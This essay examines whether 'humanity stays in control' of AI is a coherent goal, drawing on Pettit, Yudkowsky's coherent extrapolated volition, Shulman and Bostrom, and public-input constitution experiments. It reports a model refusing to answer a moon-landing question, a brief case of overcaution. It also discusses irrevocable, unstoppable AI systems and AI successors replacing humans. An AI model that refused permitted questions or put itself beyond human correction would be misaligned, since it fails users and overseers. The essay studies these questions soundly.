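# Whether Collective Human Control Over the Future Is a Well-Defined Goal

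## What the claim that humanity stays in control leaves open

Collective human control over the future is the idea that humanity as a whole, not just some humans or the machines they build, should go on deciding what becomes of the world. Company heads, governments and researchers now state it as an aim for artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a typical version on the social network X in early November 2026, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*: "People should always be in control of the future." Altman doesn't say who holds the control, how the views of many people are combined into one decision, which decisions the control covers, or how strong it must be. He does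 say how long it must last, but "always" leaves open whether people may ever choose to give it up.

The claim leaves open who the holder is, meaning the person or group in control. "People" could mean everyone alive, the citizens of a few powerful countries, or any humans as opposed to machines. If any humans will do, a dictator with obedient AI satisfies Altman's sentence. OpenAI clearly doesn't want that. Its *Introducing AI Futures* calls for a balance of power in which no one actor or small group can dominate everybody else. This rules out some holders but doesn't specify who the holder should be. OpenAI's longer statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, switches between "people", "humanity" and "society".

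Any holder of control with more than one member needs an aggregation rule, a method for turning many views into one decision. *ChatGPT maker Sam Altman says superintelligent AI should be regulated* (D'Cruze, 2023) reports that in 2023 Altman and two colleagues wrote that people worldwide should decide democratically on the limits and deployment of the most powerful systems, and that nobody had yet designed the mechanism. The statement of November 2026 leaves it to society to answer how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and it does not specify a procedure either. The choice of procedure matters because Iceland would have as much influence as India with one vote per country, but almost none with one vote per person.

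The domain, the set of decisions over which someone claims control, is just as open. The phrase "the future" sets no limits on this domain, but nobody controls volcanoes, and few people want humanity as a whole to decide whom they marry. OpenAI promises to preserve both individual freedom and humanity's control over its future, yet humanity doesn't collectively decide any matter left to individuals.

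The strength of control depends on which powers its holder has. A veto lets the holder block someone else's proposal. Correction lets the holder reverse a decision after it has taken effect. Steering lets the holder choose the direction among all the available options. A public that can only reject what companies propose has a veto but no steering, and it may or may not be right to describe that public as "in control". Formal control, which exists on paper, also differs from effective control, which changes the outcome as intended when it is used.

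The word "always" is less definite about duration than it sounds. Suppose a well-informed generation votes to hand its major decisions to AI for good. If that generation is allowed to do so, people stop being in control by their own choice. If it is not, somebody has to stop it from doing what it decided.

### What it takes to be in control

Even people who use the phrase as a guiding principle can be unsure what it means. In *Is human control over AI even possible?*, Giesea admits this about his own earlier writing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in the research literature, which discusses at length how humanity might lose control without first defining what it would lose. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a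 state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. By this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, which happens anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw.

They derive four requirements, and a parcel delivery company, one of their running examples, illustrates all of them.

The company must be able to set and reset goals. It wants parcels to arrive on time at an affordable cost. When bad weather closes a road, it has to drop the plan for any truck due to use it and send the goods another way, or accept a delay.

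It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Dispatchers find out where the trucks are, choose what to do, send instructions, and learn the results from the next round of reports. Much of the acting is indirect, as when the company sets rules for its drivers and offers them a bonus for meeting a delivery target.

A good loop is no use without enough capacity to meet disturbances, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, following the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. If a delivery company needs twenty trucks the week before Christmas and owns ten, it will fall short however well it dispatches them. It will also fall short if it has ten spare trucks but its policy forbids anyone to use them, because only the capacity it will actually use counts.

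Lastly, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. It is no problem if a driver wants to learn the guitar in the evening, but it is a problem if he earns more by taking detours. This requirement is in tension with the need for capacity, because a driver with wide discretion can cope with more surprises but can also more easily pursue his own aims.

No one meets these requirements perfectly, so control comes in degrees. It is also relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues define a function f(g, s) that returns "yes" if the goal g is plausible and the system s for pursuing it is likely enough to achieve it. Someone is in control of g if some system s available to them gives f(g, s) = yes. They can control one goal but not another, even when one is part of the other. The company, for example, controls whether parcels arrive but not how the driver takes a corner. The claim that humanity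 is in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a goal.

Chin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so someone can meet their definition of control by wanting very little. For example, a population that has learned to ask only for what AI-run institutions were going to grant after some prodding still sets goals and achieves them. Chin and colleagues do count swapping productive goals for unproductive ones as a way of losing control. This seems right, but it requires a standard for good goals that doesn't come from the ability to set and achieve them.

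### Humanity as a holder

Chin and colleagues say that humanity differs in kind as well as in size from a company with a board or a state with a government, because it has no recognised seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. What it pursues emerges from billions of people and countless institutions acting on one another through markets, culture and the competition of ideas. They add that humanity's resilience has rested on this plurality, since the parts tend not to fail in the same way at the same time. Putting humanity under a single point of control could therefore make it less resilient.

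Chin and colleagues cite the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases as cases of humanity setting goals. But governments set those goals, and elsewhere in the same work the international system is included among the "coordinated groups" from which humanity is supposed to differ. If governments may stand in for humanity, the questions of who holds control and which aggregation rule applies already have a contestable answer, namely that whoever rules a country speaks for everyone in it.

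The alternative is to infer humanity's goals from its behaviour, just as we might say that mathematics aims at mathematical truth although the field never formally adopted that goal. Chin and colleagues allow this but concede that it is rather subjective. It works well enough for a field with a narrow activity. For humanity it risks being circular, because if humanity's goals are whatever its behaviour tends towards, it can hardly fail to achieve them. Chin and colleagues describe war as humanity acting counterproductively, but this already assumes that humanity aims at its own betterment.

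Some theorists would drop the word "control" altogether. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, not command it, and that control over politics is a fantasy. The reply is that shaping conditions so that a system tends towards what one wants is already control, though imperfect. That reply seems fair when whoever is shaping the conditions knows what they want, as a ministry or a central bank does.

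### Controlling AI and controlling what happens

Many authors use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues distinguish this from losing the ability to achieve what people care about, and either can happen without the other.

Their examples include courts that receive floods of fake evidence made with AI. Each AI tool may be doing just what its user asked. Nobody has lost control of any AI system, but the court has still lost some of its control over whether it reaches the truth, and no machine has gained that control.

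The reverse case would arise if the delivery company replaced a driver with a self-driving truck from an outside supplier and couldn't inspect the truck's software or change its route. The company would still control delivery, without controlling the AI, as long as the parcels arrived and it could switch to another carrier if they didn't. The example gives no reason to think that anything similar could hold for a system far more capable than all of its customers together.

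OpenAI doesn't keep the two separate. It proposes limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to people and on whether humans can still monitor them. The purpose it gives for these limits is humanity's control over its own future. Monitoring may well be necessary for that purpose, but it isn't sufficient, as the courts show.

### Pettit's conditions for popular control

Chin and colleagues ask whether a holder gets what it sets out to get. They say much less about how the members of a collective holder should share control, and political philosophy has more to offer on that question. The best-known recent account is Philip Pettit's *On the People's Terms* (2012). His central claim is that a state's coercion does not subjugate its citizens if they share equally in controlling those in power.

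For Pettit, control is influence that gives a direction. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, repeats his illustration: a person waving his arms at a crossroads influences the traffic, while a police officer who does so controls it, because her influence imposes a pattern. Popular control needs both influence and direction. Pettit (2012) sets three conditions on the influence in *Democratic control*, the fifth chapter of *On the People's Terms*. It must be individualized, so that each citizen has a share, which the book specifies as an equal share. It must be unconditioned, meaning that it doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill, and for this Pettit relies on a citizenry that is ready to resist. It must also be efficacious, which requires shielding it from private lobbies and electoral pressures. The direction it imposes must be acceptable to people, or at least to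 those who are prepared to live with others on equal terms.

Pettit (2019) illustrates the idea with an example in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*. You travel abroad at weekends more than you can afford, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only at a week's notice. On Friday you beg for it and he refuses. He interferes with you, but on your terms, so he doesn't dominate you. A state can't give each citizen separate terms, so the most anyone can claim is an equal part in setting the terms for all. To judge whether citizens' control is effective enough, Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test". If a planning decision lowers the value of your house, you should be able to regard it as bad luck, with no reason to blame somebody's hostile will.

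People can have control under the definition by Chin and colleagues without meeting Pettit's conditions. If a benevolent AI did whatever people collectively asked but could stop at any time, people would set goals and reliably achieve them for as long as the AI stayed benevolent. Under Pettit's conditions they would have no control, because everything would depend on the AI's goodwill.

Pettit's account would need changes to apply to humanity, because it is about citizens and their state. He expressly sets aside how to determine who the citizens are, and he takes the division of the world into states as given. Humanity has no agreed list of members whose will counts, and no world government for them to control.

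Even within one country, the collective may control the government while I control nothing, because a single person's vote or activism almost never changes the outcome in a large democracy. Estlund (2014), reviewing the book in *On the People's Terms*, calls this the problem of the wrong controller, and doesn't see how our control frees me from being under the collective's power. He leaves room for a different defence, that an equal though tiny share of control helps to justify that power without removing it. If all eight billion people shared control, each person's share would be even smaller.

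### Ambiguity, vagueness and incoherence

A goal can fail to be well defined in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

An ambiguous phrase has several precise readings. Estlund's objection depends on this kind of ambiguity, since "people control the state" can mean that the group does or that each person does. Even if each of the five open questions has only two possible answers, "humanity stays in control" has 2⁵ = 32 readings, some of them incompatible.

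A vague phrase, by contrast, may have a single meaning and still have borderline cases. It is unclear, for example, how many parcels may arrive late before delivery stops being reliable, or whether a retired mathematician is part of the field of mathematics. Chin and colleagues accept that the holders of control may have vague boundaries, and don't think this makes talk of control useless. They are surely right, because nearly every word in politics is vague to some extent.

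A goal is incoherent when no interpretation of it meets all the conditions its supporters attach to it. The political scientist William Riker made this criticism of "the will of the majority". According to Ingham (2013), he held that the expression often refers to nothing, like "a two-sided triangle", even when every voter has complete and rational opinions.

In a 2015 article, Ingham raises a related objection to Pettit's theory. In Pettit's model of a working democracy, public debate produces norms that everybody accepts, and the government may not adopt a policy that violates one of them. Ingham first observes that norms everyone accepts do not guarantee a direction everyone accepts. A student, for example, can accept the rules that bind a professor's grading and still not accept the grade. He then treats each norm as the set of policies it permits, and works through a case with two citizens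 and three policies, x, y and z.

At the start, both citizens accept the norms {x, y} and {x, y, z}, and the second citizen also accepts {y}. The norms they share permit only x or y. The government prefers z to x and x to y, so it picks x, which the second citizen finds unacceptable. She then replaces {y} and {x, y} with {x}, which makes x the only policy she can accept. The only norm both citizens now share is {x, y, z}, so the government is free to choose z and does so. Because she came to accept x, the government has abandoned it for a policy she rejects.

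Ingham then proves that popular control as Pettit models it implies either that the government sometimes responds in this perverse way, or that one citizen's attitudes alone determine policy, as a dictator's would. Control through shared norms, with no perverse responses and no dictator, is therefore impossible in Pettit's model. The theorem doesn't cover every form of collective control. A defender could also accept an occasional perverse response, which would mean giving up one of the conditions.

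How much any of this matters depends on the decision being made. The choice might be between limits on AI that companies agree among themselves and a law that lets public agencies block the training of a model. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes this as the main difference between the proposals that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic made on the same day in November 2026.

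Vagueness would rarely cause problems for such a choice. It does so only when the options are close to the unclear boundary, and then people can decide where to draw the line, as countries do with the voting age.

Ambiguity does harm whenever the readings rank the options differently, as they do here. If it is enough that some humans can stop a dangerous system, both proposals might qualify. If whoever holds control must answer to voters, the law ranks higher. If all of humanity must have a say, a law passed in one country also falls short. Whoever is choosing between the proposals can remove the ambiguity by stating which reading they mean, but they will lose allies who agreed to the same words with another reading in mind.

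Incoherence cannot be fixed that way, because no policy could meet all the conditions and the goal itself does not determine which of them to drop. The chooser can still compare how many conditions each proposal breaks, and how badly, but needs some other value to judge which breach is worse.

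## Coherent extrapolated volition and who counts as humanity

A programmer who wants a superintelligence to serve humanity can't leave "humanity" vague, because the machine has to consult somebody's wishes and combine them somehow. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known attempt to specify whose wishes and how. Yudkowsky didn't think programmers were wise enough to give a superintelligence a fixed list of moral principles, or that they deserved a bigger say than anyone else. He proposed instead that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, act where those wishes agree, and hold back where they don't.

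### How the proposal works

Yudkowsky separates what someone decides from what he calls their volition. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Extrapolating a volition means making larger corrections of the same kind. The AI would model what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Fred might plan to kill Steve out of hatred but say that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, his volition doesn't include the murder. The AI would also model how people would change one another's minds if they had longer to grow up together.

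The results of extrapolating a person's volition would be uncertain, so Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone will complain tomorrow whether or not he gets a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now.

Volitions cohere when many people's volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A firm wish held by 10% of humanity could therefore cancel a weak and muddled preference held by 60%, unlike in a majority vote. Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake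 that exists. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

The first version of coherent extrapolated volition is meant to find out what kind of AI, constitution or other arrangement humanity would want, and then to replace itself with that. While writing, Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether the rules on agreement belonged in the first version, because a rule requiring compromise is hard to abolish when people must compromise on how to abolish it.

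Yudkowsky writes that programmers may not adjust a running system to suit themselves, but they may stop it, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. At some point, though, they would have to give up the power to stop it and set the AI irrevocably in motion.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online reference entry that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023, recommends the proposal only to people who are confident that they can align a superintelligence with a very complicated goal. It advises that their first AI should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that extrapolation could be the goal of their second. The entry also illustrates when an AI should hold back. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent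 them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

In a signed note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection that one proposed way of bargaining between volitions could let the 1% of people who most want to harm everybody else extract ruinous concessions. He concludes that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

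### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) shows that programmers would still decide many of the moral questions Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), argues that society has no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. The machine's findings depend on three choices: standing (whose views count), measurement (how the machine identifies each person's views) and aggregation (how it combines them).

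How someone's values are measured can change the result, even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will hurry, while one that learns from her answers to a questionnaire will save energy. Extrapolation is another way of measuring values, and Baum doubts that it always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar concluded through reasoning that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out, and he presumably didn't wish for that before he thought it through. Yudkowsky hopes that growing up together would make people kinder. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone.

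Aggregation is no easier, since letting a firm 10% cancel a muddled 60% requires a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes.

Programmers must settle all three before the system starts. They can let it revise the answers later, but the initial answers determine how it revises them. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which first came about when men voted for it.

### The candidates for standing

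Yudkowsky would start from all the humans alive today. Including even all living adults is open to challenge. Baum mentions serial killers and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that large parts of humanity may have evil preferences. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish on reflection, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. But excluding people would require someone to define who is unfit, and Baum points out that conceptions of madness have changed dramatically over time. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to consult only the people they considered wise, so he can't claim that right for himself. Including everyone is the rule that people who distrust each other could most easily accept, though it doesn't guarantee a good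 result.

About a quarter of all people are under 15, according to Baum. Countries don't let children vote because children lack knowledge and judgement, but extrapolation would supply both, so that reason for excluding them doesn't apply. Infants pose a different problem. Yudkowsky argues that a six-month-old's genes and its parents' expectations specify that it will grow into an ordinary adult, but nothing in its mind does. If the AI extrapolated the infant's mind alone, the result might be something no parent would recognise. The programmers therefore have to assume some normal course of growing up, and that assumption comes from adults.

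The argument for counting future people is that they have the most to lose and can't defend themselves. Baum cites research that typically finds people value future generations less than the present one. One objection is that future people have no minds to extrapolate, so somebody living has to guess what they would want. Who they will be also depends on the decision, since an AI that encourages large families would have different descendants to consult from one that doesn't. Yudkowsky answers that the living care about their descendants and extrapolation would include this care. This protects future people only as far as the living would, on reflection, want to protect them. He also sees a danger in letting the past rule the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and some of what would have horrified them, such as interracial marriage, was an improvement.

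Baum argues for giving livestock standing because animals can suffer, and robots that learn their values only from humans might continue the cruelties of factory farming. But a cow has interests and presumably no view on how to run the world, so a human would again have to guess. Yudkowsky would let extrapolated humanity decide whether to include chimpanzees. The Arbital entry adds that a small minority who strongly oppose cruelty should be enough to prevent it, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence exists.

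That would give animals protection without a share in control. By Philip Pettit's standard, influence that depends on someone else's goodwill isn't control. This may not matter to a cow, which couldn't use a vote, but it matters more for future people, who will eventually have their own views.

Digital minds are a harder case. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider programs that might be conscious, including emulations of human brains. They propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. If this is right, refusing a vote to a digital person looks a lot like racial discrimination.

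One could answer that communities may favour their own members, as states favour citizens over equally deserving foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital colleague may belong to a person's community more than a distant human stranger does. The more serious objection is that digital minds are easy to copy.

People who merge with machines have the most natural claim to keep their standing. Someone who gets a brain implant is still the same person who could vote the day before, and no single step of enhancement obviously ends that right. But if humans count for more than animals because their minds are more sophisticated, then, as Baum notes, the same reasoning would make ordinary humans count for less than greatly enhanced ones. Enhanced people might also never exist unless they have standing in advance, because an electorate of unenhanced people could decide to stay that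 way for good. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancements.

Some people would even count AI systems that replaced us as humanity's heirs. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. She cites Ginevra Lily Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then makes way for the main one. The best argument for this view is that every generation gives way to another with different values, and we still say that humanity goes on. If AI successors preserved what we care about, it would seem arbitrary to say humanity had ended just because they weren't biological.

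However, children don't need their parents to die out, and nobody has asked the rest of humanity whether it agrees to be replaced. Teslo says that even the milder proposal, in which humans survive and a trusted AI makes the decisions, lacks consent. If our replacements count as humanity, "humanity stays in control" could also be true of a world with no humans in it, which nearly everyone who uses the phrase means to rule out. One can accept a digital person as a fellow voter without accepting that humanity would be in control of such a world.

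### Ten billion copies and an octillion descendants

Shulman and Bostrom warn that people might create "voting-clones" to win elections. Suppose 8 billion humans have one vote each, and one owner runs 10 billion copies of a digital person who shares his opinions. If each copy can vote, the copies hold about 56% of the votes and would win even if every human voted against them.

A higher threshold would make it harder for the owner to win but wouldn't stop him. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, or 12 billion, he has to persuade 2 billion humans or run more copies. With n billion copies, their share of the votes is n/(n + 8), which reaches two-thirds at 16 billion copies and 90% at 72 billion. Coherent extrapolated volition would be at least as vulnerable to copying as an election, because billions of copies with the same firm wish cohere perfectly.

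These sums assume that a digital mind counts for no more than a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't distinguish this assumption from the more controversial idea that a single digital mind could outweigh a human. If digital minds had equal votes, they would only need to outnumber humans to outvote them.

As a remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that whoever makes copies might have to share his vote with them. The owner and his 10 billion copies would have one vote between them, and the total number of votes would stay at 8 billion. Each copy would have about a ten-billionth of a vote, which is hard to reconcile with equal moral status. Shulman and Bostrom reply that we would accept the same rule for humans if humans could duplicate themselves, so the rule doesn't discriminate against digital minds as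 such.

The rule penalises copying, whoever does it. This is convincing on the day the copies start running, but much less so thirty years later, when they have led separate lives and disagree with the owner and with each other. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, and there is no obvious date when an instance becomes a new person. Baum raises a related objection, that denying AIs the vote merely because they would win resembles what the white minority did in South Africa under apartheid.

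Copying is the fastest way to deliberately change who is in the electorate, but there are others. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which summarises a later paper by Baum, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to change the society whose values an AI adopts.

Future generations would outnumber people alive today even if nobody schemed to make that happen. Yudkowsky speaks of trillions, quadrillions or octillions of future lives. If each future person had one vote, the 8 billion people alive today would hold the following shares of the vote.

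| Future people with a vote | Share kept by the living |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion (10¹²) | 0.79% |
| 1 quadrillion (10¹⁵) | 0.0008% |
| 1 octillion (10²⁷) | 8 votes in every billion billion |

Even with just one trillion descendants, living people would keep half the votes only if each of them counted 125 times as much as a future person. The descendants couldn't vote themselves, so trustees would vote on their behalf. If everyone counted equally, whoever chose the trustees would control nearly all the votes.

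Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise over resources in which digital minds get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They think this could be over 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The same split wouldn't work for votes. Humans may still be very rich with 0.01% of the wealth, but with 0.01% of the votes they can lose every decision, including one to take that wealth away. They would need a veto over at least the decisions that could destroy them.

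### Why a vote can't settle who votes

Political theorists discussed this difficulty long before digital voters became a concern. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected the question of who makes up "the people". In 1983, Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem and argued that democratic procedure cannot solve it, because holding a vote on who belongs to the people requires first deciding who can vote.

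Suppose a referendum decides whether the ten billion copies should have the vote, and each side votes in its own interest. The proposal fails by 8 billion votes to none if only humans take part, but passes by 10 billion to 8 billion if the copies do too. Each electorate votes to keep its own membership, so neither result is evidence that it was the right electorate to ask. Holding an earlier vote on who should take part in this one would raise the same problem.

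Yudkowsky hopes that later rounds of extrapolation would correct a bad starting point, which might happen if the people included at first turned out to be generous. But he accepts that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that different starting points could lead to different stable results.

The usual way to avoid the circle is to appeal to a principle that doesn't depend on a vote. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. It explains well why one country shouldn't decide alone to build a superintelligence. But it is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects can depend on what the voters decide. A dam, for example, affects the residents of a valley only if the voters choose to build it there. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must therefore include everyone whom any possible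 outcome might affect, which in practice means giving nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

For superintelligence, that is hardly an exaggeration. But "everybody" seems to include animals, future people, and perhaps people who will exist only if the vote goes a certain way. The principle again produces the electorate in which the living hold less than 1% of the votes.

One reply is to weight votes by how much each person has at stake. This works for the dam, but here it wouldn't give the living more weight than our descendants, who have at least as much at stake as we do. Another is to give the vote only to those who must obey the decision. A trade policy can hurt foreigners without binding them, so they wouldn't get a vote on it. If an AI enforced its decisions worldwide, every living person would get a vote, and so would any digital person.

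Restricting the vote to those who must obey the decision also deals better with future people, provided the decision can be reopened. Each generation gets the vote when it comes under the rules, and can then change them. If the decision is irrevocable, later generations must live under it without ever voting on it. The problem of their standing therefore depends largely on how long the decision lasts.

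A country can tolerate some arbitrariness in its voting age because only a few citizens are near the line. Arbitrariness may be harder to tolerate in defining humanity, because the digital minds and future people in dispute could vastly outnumber the living adults whom almost everyone agrees to include. A small shift in the boundary could then decide every vote.

### Whether an extrapolated will is control

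One of Yudkowsky's stated aims is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. He expects that, if the programmers settled all this and the system worked, people's present decisions would count for something in their extrapolated volitions, and for more as they became wiser, until they could vote directly.

Chin and colleagues would ask whether people can set and reset goals and reliably achieve them. We have assumed that people can achieve their goals, but it is harder to say where they set them. Once the system runs, the AI observes the world, infers what people would want and acts on it. Yudkowsky guesses that it would hurt us if the AI argued with us or displayed its reasoning, because we ought to invent our own philosophies. That motive is considerate, but people couldn't check the AI's conclusions without seeing how it reached them.

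A defender of coherent extrapolated volition can argue that people still direct the system, because it would act differently if their minds were different. This defense is hardest to sustain when everyone objects to something that the AI predicts they would approve of if they knew more. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because we are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. He doesn't hold the AI to the same rule. He allows that horror people would predictably feel later may override what they decide now, in which case they have no way to insist on their decision.

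This differs from Pettit's example of the friend who holds something back at your request, because there you set the terms and can end the arrangement by giving notice. Under the 2004 proposal, the programmers start the system, a single judge may inspect the outcome, and after that nobody can stop it from outside. It would shut itself down if our extrapolated volitions rejected it, but the AI would decide whether they did. Humanity might get exactly what it would want on reflection without being in control. If people had knowingly chosen the system and kept a permanent off switch, they would have a veto but still could not steer it.

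## Public votes on AI behaviour and whether a collective will exists

Asking people what they want is simpler than having a machine work out what they would want, which was Yudkowsky's proposal. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

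The experiment used Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides training. A grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's list. For the public version, 1,002 adults, representative of the United States by age, gender, income and geography, used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

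Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement s by multiplying the shares of the two groups, A and B, that agreed with it:

score(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

A statement that 85% of each group agreed with would have scored 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

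*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, but it required much more than a majority. Neither group's share of agreement can exceed 1, so a statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups. A little over a quarter of the smaller group, which had about 35% of the participants, could therefore keep out a statement that everyone else wanted. That is roughly 10% of all participants. Yudkowsky would also have let 10% of humanity block the rest, but only if their wish was firm. In the 2023 exercise, whether 10% could block a statement depended on which group they were in.

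About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions and did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

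Somewhat awkwardly, the public's model resembled Americans less than the other model did on opinion survey questions, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so they could show that the public had changed the model but not that the model did what the public asked.

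### Who set the agenda

Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, discloses many decisions that the organisers made before and after the vote. They admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without this background had been confused. They started the discussion with 21 statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's constitution. CIP alone moderated the submissions and reduced them to 275. It removed duplicates, hateful statements and nonsense, but also a proposal that AI should report illegal activity, reasoning that the model couldn't do this. Participants therefore didn't vote on whether an AI should report illegal activity if it could.

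Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. This set the cut-off at 0.723, so it didn't come from a theory of consent either.

The statements that missed the cut-off included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. The researchers also didn't ask participants how to trade off the principles that did get in, and left that to the model. The process therefore settled many matters on which participants largely agreed, but gave the model no instructions on how to weigh individual liberty against the common good.

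### Public input since 2023

OpenAI ran a similar project two years later, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model applying the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals, and after an internal review the company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

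OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents work of this kind as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. That claim is too strong, because people have neither a veto nor steering if a company is free to ignore their answers. They do have influence, but it depends on the company's goodwill, and Pettit's second condition rules out such dependence.

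Other exercises were more in-depth or involved more people. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people from the United States and India read briefings, questioned experts and discussed AI agents in small groups. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Also in November 2025, Anthropic began a survey of 51,993 Americans about AI. In October 2026, CIP reported on a test of how models handle free expression, which it had built with input from 2,200 people in three countries.

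Accounts differ on how much this has changed. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its own year, claims that labs and governments adopt CIP's evaluations to steer models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, finds that large companies have explored democratic governance of alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it. Both could be true, because a company can adopt a test without letting the public decide what happens when a model fails it.

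Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would give the public a firmer role. Every two years, a council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three AI constitutions from submissions by labs, research organisations and large petitions. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council would have a real ability to steer AI, but only by choosing among constitutions written by others, and only at companies that want the contracts.

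Hardly anyone has time to take part in many discussions, so Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, give each person an AI agent that interviews them and then argues on their behalf with other people's agents. At first the agents represented simulated people and drafted policies in ordinary prose. In a thousand such discussions, they agreed at the earliest possible round. Disagreement persisted only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

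This is a reason to be careful with the consensus of 2023. People can easily agree that a chatbot should respect free speech and that it should avoid harm, but agreeing is harder when it can't do both. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses a dataset of preferences called PRISM, goes further, arguing that the industry's search for a single aligned model rests on an illusion of consensus.

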